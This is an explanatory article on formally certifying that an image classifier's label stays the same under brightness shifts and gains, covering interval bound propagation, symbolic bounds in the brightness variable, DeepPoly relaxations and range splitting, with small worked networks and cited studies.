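# Certifying that an image classifier's prediction survives brightness changes, using intervals

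## What it means to certify a prediction against brightness changes

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "zebra". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from examples, so no programmer wrote the rules they follow, and a small change to a picture sometimes changes the label for no reason a person can see. Certifying a prediction against brightness changes means proving that the network gives one particular picture the same label at every brightness in a stated range. A program called a verifier produces the proof by calculating with the whole range at once, most simply by replacing each pixel value with an interval.

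Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the example of a picture of a dog that a network labels "dog". The property to prove is that the network also predicts "dog" for any picture slightly brighter or darker than that one. This property can be stated exactly in mathematics. Proving that the network recognises dogs in general is impossible, because nobody can define mathematically what a dog looks like.

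### Pixels, scores and the margin

A classifier receives a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits for such experiments, are 28 by 28 pixels, so each is a list of 784 numbers.

The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, sums the results and adds a constant. In the networks that matter here the unit then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is the function

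ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer skips this step and outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If "dog" scores 4.1, "zebra" scores 3.6 and every other class scores lower, the margin is 0.5. When the brightness changes, the margin still refers to the class the network predicted for the original image. As long as the margin stays above zero, the label does not change.

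### Shift, gain and clipping

A brightness shift adds one number b to every pixel, with b somewhere between −β and β. With β = 0.1, the picture may become lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the distance from black to white. (Whether real changes of light look like this is a separate matter.) A pixel that starts at 0.95 would end up at 1.05 under the largest shift, outside the allowed range. Clipping forces it back:

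clip(z) = min(max(z, 0), 1).

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) includes clipping in its definition of a brightness change. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) defines the change as x + b, without clipping. The two versions agree if every pixel of the original image lies between β and 1 − β, which is not true of many images. An MNIST digit, for example, is a light stroke on a black background. Darkening it by 0.1 with clipping dims the stroke and leaves the background at 0. Without clipping, the background drops to −0.1, a value no image file contains. A proof for one version therefore does not automatically hold for the other, and two published values of β are comparable only if both studies handled values outside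 the range from 0 to 1 in the same way.

Gain, the other common change, multiplies every pixel by one number. A gain of 1.2 takes a pixel of 0.2 to 0.24 and a pixel of 0.8 to 0.96, and leaves a black pixel unchanged.

Papers use the names "brightness" and "contrast" inconsistently. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, call plain multiplication contrast, and so does *VerifIoU* (2024), a study of object detectors. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) calls the same operation brightness. Elboher and colleagues also verify "contrast", but they scale each pixel's distance from a fixed mean value μ by a factor c. With μ = 0.5 and c = 1.2, the pixel at 0.8 rises to 0.86 and the pixel at 0.2 falls to 0.14, whereas a plain gain of 1.2 lightens both. For a pixel value x, their formula expands to cx + (1 − c)μ, which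 is a gain and a shift combined.

| Work | What "brightness" does to a pixel x | What "contrast" does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues | x + b | cx |
| *VerifIoU* | x + b | cx |
| Mohapatra and colleagues | adds b, then clips | multiplies by 1 + c, then clips |
| Elboher and colleagues | x + b | μ + c(x − μ) |
| *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* | cx, then clips | cx + b, then clips |

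A claim that a network is "robust to contrast" therefore means little without the formula. From here on, "shift" means adding b and "gain" means multiplying, regardless of the terms used in a given study.

### The property itself

Write f(x) for the label that the network gives to image x. The property to certify is:

for every b in [−β, β], f(clip(x + b)) = f(x).

Equivalently, the smallest margin anywhere in the range must be greater than zero, a form better suited to calculation. Mohapatra and colleagues pose the problem this way for lighting, colour and rotation. A proof for one β also covers every smaller β, since the smaller range lies inside the larger.

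A certificate must cover every allowed brightness shift, so checking the labels at a handful of brightness levels can mislead, as a toy network shows. Its input image has two pixels, 0.4 and 0.6, and the network first computes their average, a. Class A scores 0.02 + 2·ReLU(a − 0.55), and class B scores ReLU(a − 0.52). With β = 0.1, no pixel needs clipping, so a shift of b moves the average from 0.5 to 0.5 + b.

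| Shift b | Average a | Score of A | Score of B | Margin of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The classifier predicts class A for the darkest picture, the original and the brightest, so testing only those three would miss that it predicts B for every b strictly between 0.04 and 0.06. The bends in ReLU cause this. Without them, and without clipping, each score would follow a straight line as b changes, so a label that held at both ends of the range would hold everywhere between.

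A finer grid would catch this particular failure, but another network may fail over a narrower range. Mohapatra and colleagues give an example with rotation. If an attacker tries a million evenly spaced angles from 0° to 90° and fails at both 30° and 30.00009°, an angle between those two could still fool the classifier. Luck is not a safe way to find failures either. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, points out that small harmful perturbations are rarely met by chance, even though they take little computation to find. Exhaustive testing is impossible when b can take any real value, but it becomes possible when pixels can hold only the whole numbers from 0 to 255, as in an ordinary image file, because the number of distinct shifts is then finite.

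Albarghouthi's formula for the dog example allows more images than the surrounding text describes. It includes any image in which each pixel is within 0.1 of its original value, so one pixel may lighten while its neighbour darkens. This set contains every uniform brightness shift of up to 0.1, along with a vast number of speckled images that no such shift could produce. A proof that the prediction holds for the whole set therefore covers brightness shifts too. But if a speckled image changes the prediction, that disproves only the claim about the whole set, and the prediction may still survive every uniform shift.

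The property also concerns only one image at a time, because x is fixed. A proof for one photograph of a dog does not apply to another, even of the same dog. Elboher and colleagues, who studied a prototype Airbus classifier for objects on runways, therefore set out to analyse each of the 1,145 test images that the network had classified correctly. Pei and colleagues call a model locally safe if the property holds for one input and globally safe if it holds for all inputs, and they describe global safety as much harder to achieve. Most work on brightness considers single images, but *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) attempts bounds for a whole network, over brightness ranges such as 0 to 0.25.

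### What a verifier can answer

Given a network, an image and a β, a verifier can give three answers. "Proved" means the property holds. "Refuted" means it fails, as shown by a counterexample, which is a specific b in the range at which the label changes, such as 0.05 in the toy network. "Unknown" means the verifier ran out of time or its method was too coarse to decide. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, label these answers robust, non-robust and unknown. Elboher and colleagues report them as UNSAT, SAT and UNKNOWN. These names can confuse a newcomer because the verifier is searching for an input that violates the property, so UNSAT means no such input exists and the property holds.

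A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of something false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A certificate requires soundness but not completeness. A verifier that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless, so it also matters how often a sound verifier reaches a decision.

People use incomplete verifiers mostly because they need less computation. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so in practice the worst cases become unmanageable as networks grow. Instead of finding the exact minimum of the margin, an incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on it, which is easier. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains the logic. If the lower bound is above zero, the true minimum must be too, and the property is proved. If the bound is −0.3, the true minimum could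 be −0.2 or 0.4, so the result is "unknown". Interval arithmetic gives the bounds of this kind that need the least computation.

A counterexample is easier to check than a proof, because anyone can run the network on it once. The rules of the annual competition for these tools reflect this difference. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. When two tools disagreed, the one claiming a violation had to produce a valid counterexample.

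A method that is sound on paper can also be unsound as a running program, because the mathematics usually assumes exact real numbers and computers round. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples slightly outside the stated input range, so a proof and a counterexample for the same question could in principle both count as correct. The organisers stopped accepting such counterexamples in 2026. Under the new rule, a brightness change of b = 0.1000001 would not refute a claim about β = 0.1. The organisers concede that results extremely close to the boundary may still depend on how a machine does its arithmetic.

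Verifiers can also contain ordinary software errors, so a "proved" result is only as trustworthy as the software that produced it. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built test problems with known answers and found several problems with numerical tolerances and an implementation bug in popular verifiers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) ran general-purpose program checkers on the code of neural networks, with 900 seconds per problem. Most verdicts were inconclusive and 3% were wrong. Those checkers were not designed for neural networks, so the 3% figure is weak evidence about specialised verifiers.

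### Certified accuracy

The usual summary for a set of test images is certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves stable over the stated range. Both conditions are needed because the stability check only compares the network's predictions with each other. A network that confidently mistakes a dog for a zebra can pass the check at every brightness. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

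Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because an image that the verifier cannot decide counts against the network even if the network is stable there. Figures from Ladner and colleagues show how much this can matter, though they concern pixel noise of up to 2/255, not brightness. The networks classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and one of the strongest verifiers had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified images, which gives an upper bound on the true share.

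| Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wider version | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The wider network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the narrower network's. But the verifier timed out more than twice as often on the wider network, and if enough of those undecided images are stable, the wider network is more robust.

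## Giving every pixel its own interval

The way a verifier represents the range of brightness strongly affects how many images it leaves undecided. The simplest representation, pixel intervals, gives each pixel its own lower and upper bound and treats the pixels as free to vary independently. The resulting proofs are valid, but the method fails to certify many networks that are stable.

### From a brightness range to intervals

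Take a pixel with value x and a shift b between −β and β. Clipping never reverses the order of two values, so the darkest result comes from b = −β and the lightest from b = β. The pixel's interval is therefore

[max(0, x − β), min(1, x + β)].

For a gain, let the multiplier lie between 1 − γ and 1 + γ, with γ no greater than 1. Pixel values are never negative, so the smallest multiplier gives the darkest result. With clipping, the interval is

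[(1 − γ)x, min(1, (1 + γ)x)].

In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) tested an early verifier on a different set of images, produced by a change they called "brightening". For a chosen number δ, each pixel whose value x is at least 1 − δ may take any value in the interval [x, 1], and every other pixel keeps its value. In their example, δ is 0.2 and the pixels are 0.6, 0.85 and 0.9. The first pixel stays at 0.6, while the other two range over [0.85, 1] and [0.9, 1].

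| Original pixel | Shift, β = 0.1 | Gain, γ = 0.2 | Brightening, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 0.1] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| 0.1 | [0, 0.2] | [0.08, 0.12] | [0.1, 0.1] |
| 0.5 | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.5, 0.5] |
| 0.95 | [0.85, 1] | [0.76, 1] | [0.95, 1] |

Brightening can only make pixels lighter, and it affects only those that are already nearly white. With a small δ, it may affect none. Gehr and colleagues tested six values of δ, from 0.001 to 0.085. In an ordinary image file, the lightest value below white is 254/255, or about 0.996. At δ = 0.001, the only pixels that reach the threshold are therefore already white and can't get lighter. The set then contains only the original image, so a proof for that set doesn't show that the prediction survives a brightness change.

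*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) reused this set for another verifier. Results on "brightening" in this line of work therefore concern nearly white pixels, and their δ is not comparable to the β of a shift.

Setting up the intervals takes very little code. *Certification of Robustness using Intervals*, a tutorial notebook for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, computes the intervals for a clipped shift by adding and subtracting the maximum shift at each pixel and clipping the results. For brightening, it sets the interval's upper bound to 1 wherever a pixel exceeds the threshold.

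### Interval bound propagation

The next step, called interval bound propagation, is to compute bounds for each layer of the network from the bounds of the layer before. Interval arithmetic is older than computers, but Albarghouthi dates its use in verifying neural networks to several papers from 2018, including *AI2*. Another of these papers, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), describes the procedure compactly.

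Describe each interval by its centre c, the midpoint, and its radius r, half the width. The interval [0.4, 0.6] has centre 0.5 and radius 0.1. Let W be the table of a layer's weights, with one row per unit, and let the bias be the constant that each unit adds. Before the ReLU step,

new centre = Wc + bias,

new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is the same table with every minus sign removed. The absolute values are there because a unit's weighted sum is highest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper bound and every input with a negative weight is at its lower bound. Each input then pushes the sum above its centre by the size of its weight times its radius. The lowest sum comes from the opposite arrangement.

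Clipping can move the starting centre away from the original picture. A black pixel under a clipped shift of up to 0.1 has the interval [0, 0.1], so its centre is 0.05 and its radius is only 0.05.

*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) gives the same bounds without using centres. The lower bound of a unit is its positive weights times the lower bounds of the inputs, plus its negative weights times the upper bounds, plus the bias. Gowal and colleagues prefer centres and radii because that form needs two matrix multiplications per layer instead of four.

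ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it can simply act on both ends of an interval:

[l, u] becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

For example, [−1, 2] becomes [0, 2], and [−3, −1] becomes [0, 0]. The program then converts the result back to a centre and a radius and moves on to the next layer.

At the output, each class has an interval for its score. Subtracting the highest upper bound among the other classes from the predicted class's lower bound gives a lower bound on the margin. If this bound is above zero, the prediction stays the same for every brightness change the intervals cover. In an example from Albarghouthi, two classes have the intervals [0.1, 0.2] and [0.3, 0.4], so the second class always scores higher. With [0.1, 0.2] and [0.15, 0.4], the intervals overlap and the test is inconclusive.

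Gowal and colleagues also give a sharper test that merges the last layer with the subtraction. Suppose class A scores 2h + 0.1 and class B scores h, where h is a unit with the interval [0, 0.4]. Computed separately, the scores lie in [0.1, 0.9] and [0, 0.4], and the margin appears to go as low as 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. But both scores depend on the same h. Subtracting the formulas first gives a margin of h + 0.1, which is at least 0.1, so A always outscores B.

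The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice on an ordinary image. More precise methods can need far more memory. For example, zonotopes, which are shapes that retain some of the relations between values, can grow hundreds of times larger than intervals, according to the notebook.

### A stable network that pixel intervals cannot certify

Consider a network with two input pixels, 0.6 and 0.4, and a single hidden unit

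h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Class A scores h and class B always scores 0.1, so the margin of A is h − 0.1. When b is between −0.1 and 0.1, no pixel needs clipping, and adding b to both pixels leaves their difference at 0.2. So h is 0.2 and the margin is 0.1 at every brightness in the range, which means the property holds.

Interval bound propagation gives a different picture.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
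|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.1 | [0.5, 0.7] |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.1 | [0.3, 0.5] |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 | 0.2 | [0, 0.4] |
| h | 0.2 | 0.2 | [0, 0.4] |
| Margin, h − 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | [−0.1, 0.3] |

The lower bound on the margin is −0.1, so the verifier has to answer "unknown".

The −0.1 comes from an image in which both pixels are 0.5. Producing that image requires darkening the first pixel by 0.1 and lightening the second by 0.1, which no uniform shift can do. The network does switch to class B on that image, so the arithmetic is exact for the chosen set of images. The error comes from choosing a set that includes images like this one.

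The method would succeed on a narrower range. For a general β, the radius of x₁ − x₂ is 2β, so the lower bound on the margin stays positive only if β is below 0.05. But even with clipping, this network keeps its label for every shift smaller than 0.5, which is ten times the limit we can prove with pixel intervals.

Albarghouthi calls intervals "non-relational" because they bound each value separately and cannot express a connection between two values. His example is the set of points (x, x) with x between 0 and 1. These points form a diagonal line, but the smallest box around them is the whole unit square. A brightness shift traces the same kind of line. In the two-pixel network, the line runs from (0.5, 0.3) to (0.7, 0.5), and pixel intervals replace it with a square. For an MNIST digit, the intervals replace a one-dimensional path with a box in 784 dimensions.

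### Why the signs of the weights matter

The size of this loss in the first layer follows from the weights. Suppose a unit has weights w₁ to wₙ, and a shift adds b to every pixel without clipping. The unit's weighted sum changes by

w₁b + w₂b + … + wₙb = bΣw.

A brightness change adds the same amount, at most β in size, to every pixel, so it moves a weighted sum of the pixels by at most β|Σw| in either direction. Separate intervals of radius β let each pixel vary independently, so they allow the sum to move by up to βΣ|w|. Positive and negative weights cancel in |Σw| but not in Σ|w|, so the two bounds are equal only if no two weights have opposite signs.

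The first three rows below use weights from illustrations in *AI2*. The last row uses the Sobel filter, a classic edge detector. β is 0.1 in every row.

| Weights | Largest movement under a shift | Movement that pixel intervals allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1, 0, −1, 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1, −1, 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| −1, 0, 1, −2, 0, 2, −1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

An edge detector compares the pixels on one side of a point with those on the other, so its weights sum to zero and a uniform change of brightness cancels out. Units like this help make a network stable under a brightness shift, but they can also make it hard to certify, because pixel intervals overestimate the change in their output the most.

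The gap also tends to widen as the number of inputs grows. If a unit's n weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, as is common before training, the average of Σ|w| is √n times the average of |Σw|. For a unit connected to all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, that factor is 28. Training changes the weights, so 28 is only a rough guide for a trained network.

With a gain, the overestimate from pixel intervals also depends on the image. A gain multiplies every pixel x by the same number, between 1 − γ and 1 + γ. Without clipping, this multiplies the weighted sum Σwx by the same number, so the sum changes by at most γ|Σwx|. Separate pixel intervals let it change by up to γΣ|w|x. For example, an edge detector's weighted sum over an evenly grey patch stays zero under any gain, but the intervals still let it move in both directions.

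Clipping weakens the cancellation, because a pixel that has reached white stops changing while its neighbours continue. For example, a shift of 0.1 raises a pixel at 0.95 only to 1 but raises a pixel at 0.5 to 0.6, so their difference falls from 0.45 to 0.40. The output of a unit whose weights sum to zero can therefore change slightly in very light or very dark parts of an image, and the formula β|Σw| applies only where no pixel clips.

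The brightening set in *AI2* lets pixels vary independently by definition, so pixel intervals describe it exactly, and the bounds for each first-layer unit are exact too.

Per-pixel intervals work less well for rotation than for a brightness shift. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) points out that even a small geometric change can produce pixel intervals too large for effective verification. For instance, a pixel beside a sharp edge may go from black to white when the picture turns by a few degrees. Under a brightness shift, no interval is wider than 2β and the pixel can take every value in it, so the intervals lose only the link between pixels.

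*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that bounds each pixel above and below by straight lines that depend on the angle of rotation. The paper points out that if the slopes of those lines are zero, the bounds no longer depend on the angle and become plain intervals.

### Losses in later layers

Later layers can lose precision even when the first layer loses none. An example is the toy network used earlier to show the danger of testing only a few brightness levels. It averages two pixels, 0.4 and 0.6, and both weights are positive, so pixel intervals give the correct range for the average a, from 0.4 to 0.6. Class B scores ReLU(a − 0.52), as before. Class A now scores 0.05 + 2·ReLU(a − 0.55), with the constant raised from 0.02 to 0.05. This change makes the network stable, with a smallest margin of 0.02 at a = 0.55.

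Intervals cannot prove that the margin stays positive. ReLU(a − 0.55) lies between 0 and 0.05, and ReLU(a − 0.52) lies between 0 and 0.08. These bounds allow a margin as low as 0.05 + 0 − 0.08 = −0.03, with the first unit at 0 and the second at 0.08. But the second unit outputs 0.08 only when the average a is 0.6, and the first unit then outputs 0.05.

*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes such combinations as "individually feasible but not jointly realizable". In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call this difficulty by its general name, the dependency problem.

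The losses can also multiply with depth. The notebook illustrates this with a layer that rotates a square by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the result is √2 times as wide as the original square. Eight such layers would return the square to its starting position, but drawing a new box after each layer would make the final box 16 times too wide. Real layers do not just rotate their input, and ReLU can narrow intervals, so the bounds in a trained network do not necessarily become this loose. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* still describes the same tendency for loose bounds in one layer to produce looser ones in the next. In their experiments, Gehr and colleagues proved substantially more properties with zonotopes than with boxes.

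### What a proof covers and what a failure leaves open

As in the dog example, a proof for the whole box also covers brightness changes, because every shifted image lies inside the box. This remains true despite the losses in later layers, because the bounds after each layer contain every output that the layer can produce from inputs within the previous bounds. The final bounds therefore contain the scores of every shifted image, and any extra scores they include can only reduce the lower bound on the margin.

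Results on pixel noise therefore apply directly to brightness changes. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, trained networks with interval bound propagation and then checked them with a complete verifier. On MNIST, where each pixel could change independently by up to 0.3, one of their networks reached 98.52% ordinary accuracy and 94.00% certified accuracy. These changes include every uniform brightness shift of up to 0.3, so the network classifies at least 94% of the test digits correctly under all such shifts.

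Certificates that let each pixel vary separately also cover uniform brightness shifts, but fewer colour photographs can be certified this way. With pixels free to move by 8/255, or about 0.03, a comparable network for CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of 35.35%. The share that is stable under uniform shifts could be much higher, because the box also contains many images that are not uniform shifts. Kaulen and colleagues also report that methods based on interval bound propagation still give the best results in this kind of training, despite the looseness of the bounds. Training gives these networks weights that suit the method, which an ordinary classifier lacks.

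The earlier caveat about rounding applies here too, and Szász and colleagues show that even the order in which the deployed program adds numbers can matter. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) defines an interval calculation that works directly on rounded operations and is sound for the rounded network.

A failed check, however, does not show that a brightness change can alter the prediction. The low bound may come from an image that is not a brightness shift of the original, as in the two-pixel network, or from a combination of unit values that no image produces, as in the averaging network. A complete verifier removes only the second cause. Given the box around the two-pixel image, it would find the image with both pixels at 0.5, which is not a shift, and answer "refuted". Anyone who gets a counterexample from a pixel box should therefore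 check whether every pixel changed by the same amount, apart from clipping.

An example from Gehr and colleagues shows how much larger the box can be. They took an MNIST image of an 8 and set δ to 0.085, which put 84 pixels above the threshold. If each pixel is stored as a 64-bit number, these pixels can form more than 10^1154 different images. With the 256 levels of an ordinary image file, each of the 84 pixels can take up to 22 values, which still allows up to about 10^113 images. A uniform shift of up to 0.085, in whole steps on the same scale, produces at most 43 images.

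Gehr and colleagues deliberately let each pixel vary independently within its own interval, to cover pictures in which only part of the scene brightens, for instance because of shadows. For a uniform change, this discards the most important fact, that all the pixels share the same b. Elboher and colleagues keep that fact by making b an input to the network.

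## Keeping one brightness number for the whole image

Making b the network's input is enough to certify the two-pixel network. Other networks need more work, because ReLU units can loosen the bounds again in later layers.

### An extra layer in front of the network

Elboher and colleagues put a new input layer in front of the network. It holds a copy of every pixel of the original image, written x′, and one extra neuron for b. Each pixel of the old input layer receives its own copy with weight 1 and b with weight 1, and adds no constant, so it computes

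xᵢ = x′ᵢ + b.

Each pixel input x′ᵢ is fixed at its value in the photograph, and the brightness change b can range from −β to β. The new layer only computes weighted sums, so the combined network is still an ordinary neural network. Checking a different photograph only requires changing the fixed values.

Mohapatra and colleagues had earlier built a tool called Semantify-NN on the same idea. Their version stores the pixel values in the layer as constants, which leaves b as the only input. Verifiers written for pixel noise already accept a lower and an upper bound for each input, so they can check brightness changes over [−β, β] without modification.

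For a gain, the single neuron holds the multiplier c, which ranges from 1 − γ to 1 + γ, and connects to pixel i with weight xᵢ. Elboher and colleagues' version of contrast uses the weight x′ᵢ − μ and adds the constant μ. The weights now depend on the image, so each image needs its own network.

The extra layer doesn't help if the verifier computes plain intervals one layer at a time. In the two-pixel network, both pixels get the same intervals as before, and the intervals don't record that both pixels depend on the same number. Without clipping, we can merge the added layer into the network's first layer, because both compute weighted sums. A unit with weights w₁ to wₙ then receives b with the single weight Σw. Interval arithmetic now correctly finds that the unit can move by up to β|Σw|, instead of βΣ|w|, though the merge doesn't fix the same problem in later layers.

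### Writing each value as a formula in b

A more thorough approach stores every value in the network as a formula in terms of b, and turns it into an interval only when a number is needed. The formulas for the two-pixel network, with b between −0.1 and 0.1, are below.

| Quantity | Formula | Range | Range from pixel intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 + b | [0.5, 0.7] | [0.5, 0.7] |
| x₂ | 0.4 + b | [0.3, 0.5] | [0.3, 0.5] |
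| x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 | [0.2, 0.2] | [0, 0.4] |
| h | 0.2 | [0.2, 0.2] | [0, 0.4] |
| Margin, h − 0.1 | 0.1 | [0.1, 0.1] | [−0.1, 0.3] |

The b cancels in the third row, so the margin is exactly 0.1. This proves the property with about as much arithmetic as the failed attempt took.

Zonotopes give the same result in different notation. In a zonotope, each value is a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, called generators, which each lie between −1 and 1. With one generator e, the two pixels are 0.6 + 0.1e and 0.4 + 0.1e, and their difference is 0.2. Pixel intervals are equivalent to giving each pixel its own generator, which makes the difference 0.2 + 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂, ranging from 0 to 0.4. An unclipped brightness shift traces a straight line segment through the space of images, and a zonotope with one generator is also a straight line segment, so it contains exactly the shifted images.

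The formulas stay exact through every weighted sum and through any ReLU whose input keeps the same sign over the whole range, because such a unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs 0. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) call these units stable in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. The formulas can stop being exact at unstable units, whose input may be negative for some b and positive for others. The output then has a bend, which no single straight-line formula can describe.

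DeepPoly, the verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, encloses the bend between two straight lines. If the input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

and from below ReLU(z) is at least 0 and at least z. DeepPoly keeps only one of the two lower lines, because keeping both could make the number of constraints explode. It chooses z if u is greater than −l and 0 otherwise, which gives the smaller area between the lines. In an example from the paper, two pixels vary independently between −1 and 1, and a unit adds two ReLU outputs. The true maximum of that sum is 2. Intervals allow 4, and DeepPoly's lines allow 3.

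An older method, ReluVal, drops the formula at an unstable unit and continues with a plain interval. According to the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a successor called Neurify uses lines as bounds instead, which preserves part of the dependence on the input. The survey cites a finding that this removes about 60% more of the overestimate. But it also notes that the new bounds do not always lie inside the old ones, so a line can be worse than an interval for a particular unit.

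The averaging network shows how much an unstable unit can cost even when every value depends on the same b. Its average is a = 0.5 + b, class A scores 0.05 + 2·ReLU(a − 0.55), and class B scores ReLU(a − 0.52). Both ReLUs are unstable. DeepPoly's rule bounds the first from below by 0 and the second from above by 0.4b + 0.04. The margin is therefore at least

0.05 − (0.4b + 0.04) = 0.01 − 0.4b,

which falls to −0.03 at b = 0.1. Plain intervals gave −0.03 as well. The true minimum is 0.02, so the network is stable and the verifier still has to answer "unknown".

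### Splitting the range

Splitting means dividing the range of b into pieces and verifying each piece separately. If the label holds on every piece, it holds on the whole range. This helps even with plain pixel intervals, because a narrow piece limits how much the brightness change can differ between pixels.

In the two-pixel network, splitting the brightness range into k equal pieces gives each pixel interval a radius of 0.1/k. The difference x₁ − x₂ then has a radius of 0.2/k, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.1 − 0.2/k on every piece.

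| Pieces | Lower bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | unknown |
| 2 | 0 | unknown |
| 3 | 0.033 | proved |
| 10 | 0.08 | proved |
| 20 | 0.09 | proved |

With two pieces, certification just fails, because the bound has to be above zero. As the number of pieces grows, the bound approaches the true margin of 0.1 more and more slowly, since halving the error takes twice as many pieces. Mohapatra and colleagues note that computation time grows in proportion to the number of pieces. They needed only a few for colour changes, but estimated that rotation would need about 40,000.

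For a given ReLU network and image, the error of the interval bounds shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the pieces once they are narrow. So if the smallest margin in the range is above zero, splitting the range into enough pieces will prove the property, at least in exact arithmetic. A margin close to zero may require an impractical number of pieces. If the label changes somewhere in the range, no number of pieces will produce a proof, and the verifier should look for a counterexample by running the network at individual values of b.

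The position of the cuts matters too. With pixel intervals, the averaging network needs six equal pieces, but seven fail. With six pieces, the piece containing the bend at b = 0.05 ends at about 0.067. With seven, it ends at about 0.071, which is far enough for class B's upper bound to pass class A's lower bound of 0.05. Cutting existing pieces in two never loosens interval bounds, but moving the cuts can. DeepPoly's lines need only three pieces for this network, because narrower pieces leave fewer units unstable and the lines are exact where no unit is unstable.

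Cohen and colleagues, who compared verifiers for rotation, describe the resulting trade-off, in which fast methods with loose bounds rely heavily on splitting, while slower, more precise methods avoid splitting too finely.

In practice nobody knows the right number of pieces in advance. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen describe two common strategies and their faults. Uniform splitting fixes the number at the start, so some pieces may be too wide to verify and others narrower than necessary. Branch and bound starts with the whole range and splits only what fails, so it spends time on pieces that are too wide. On the two-pixel network, repeated halving fails on the whole range and on both halves before it succeeds on the four quarters, so it takes seven runs when three would have been enough.

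Their own tool, VeeP, moves through the range from one end and chooses the width of each piece from the results of the last few. It estimates how the lower bound on the margin falls as a piece gets wider, and how much of the range the verifier proves per second. For a piece of width w, they found that this speed roughly follows

speed = A·w·e^(−Cw),

where A and C are numbers that VeeP fits as it goes. Very narrow pieces are inefficient because each run has a minimum cost. Very wide ones are inefficient because the verifier's own refinement steps make the time grow exponentially. The formula peaks at w = 1/C, so VeeP tries that width, or the widest piece it expects to succeed if that is narrower. On one photograph with a brightness range of 0.2, it began with fixed widths of 0.0001 and 0.001 and then chose 0.0028. In their experiments it certified larger ranges than either of the other strategies,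 and in less time.

VeeP stops when it fails to certify a piece of a preset minimum width. Everything certified up to that point is sound if the underlying verifier is sound. VeeP then assumes that the label changes in the next tiny piece, but it doesn't have to produce an image that proves this, so the stopping point is not a counterexample.

Splitting requires many more checks when several quantities vary, because every combination of pieces needs its own check. If rotation, contrast and brightness all vary, cutting each range into four pieces makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 checks per image, and cutting each into ten makes 1,000.

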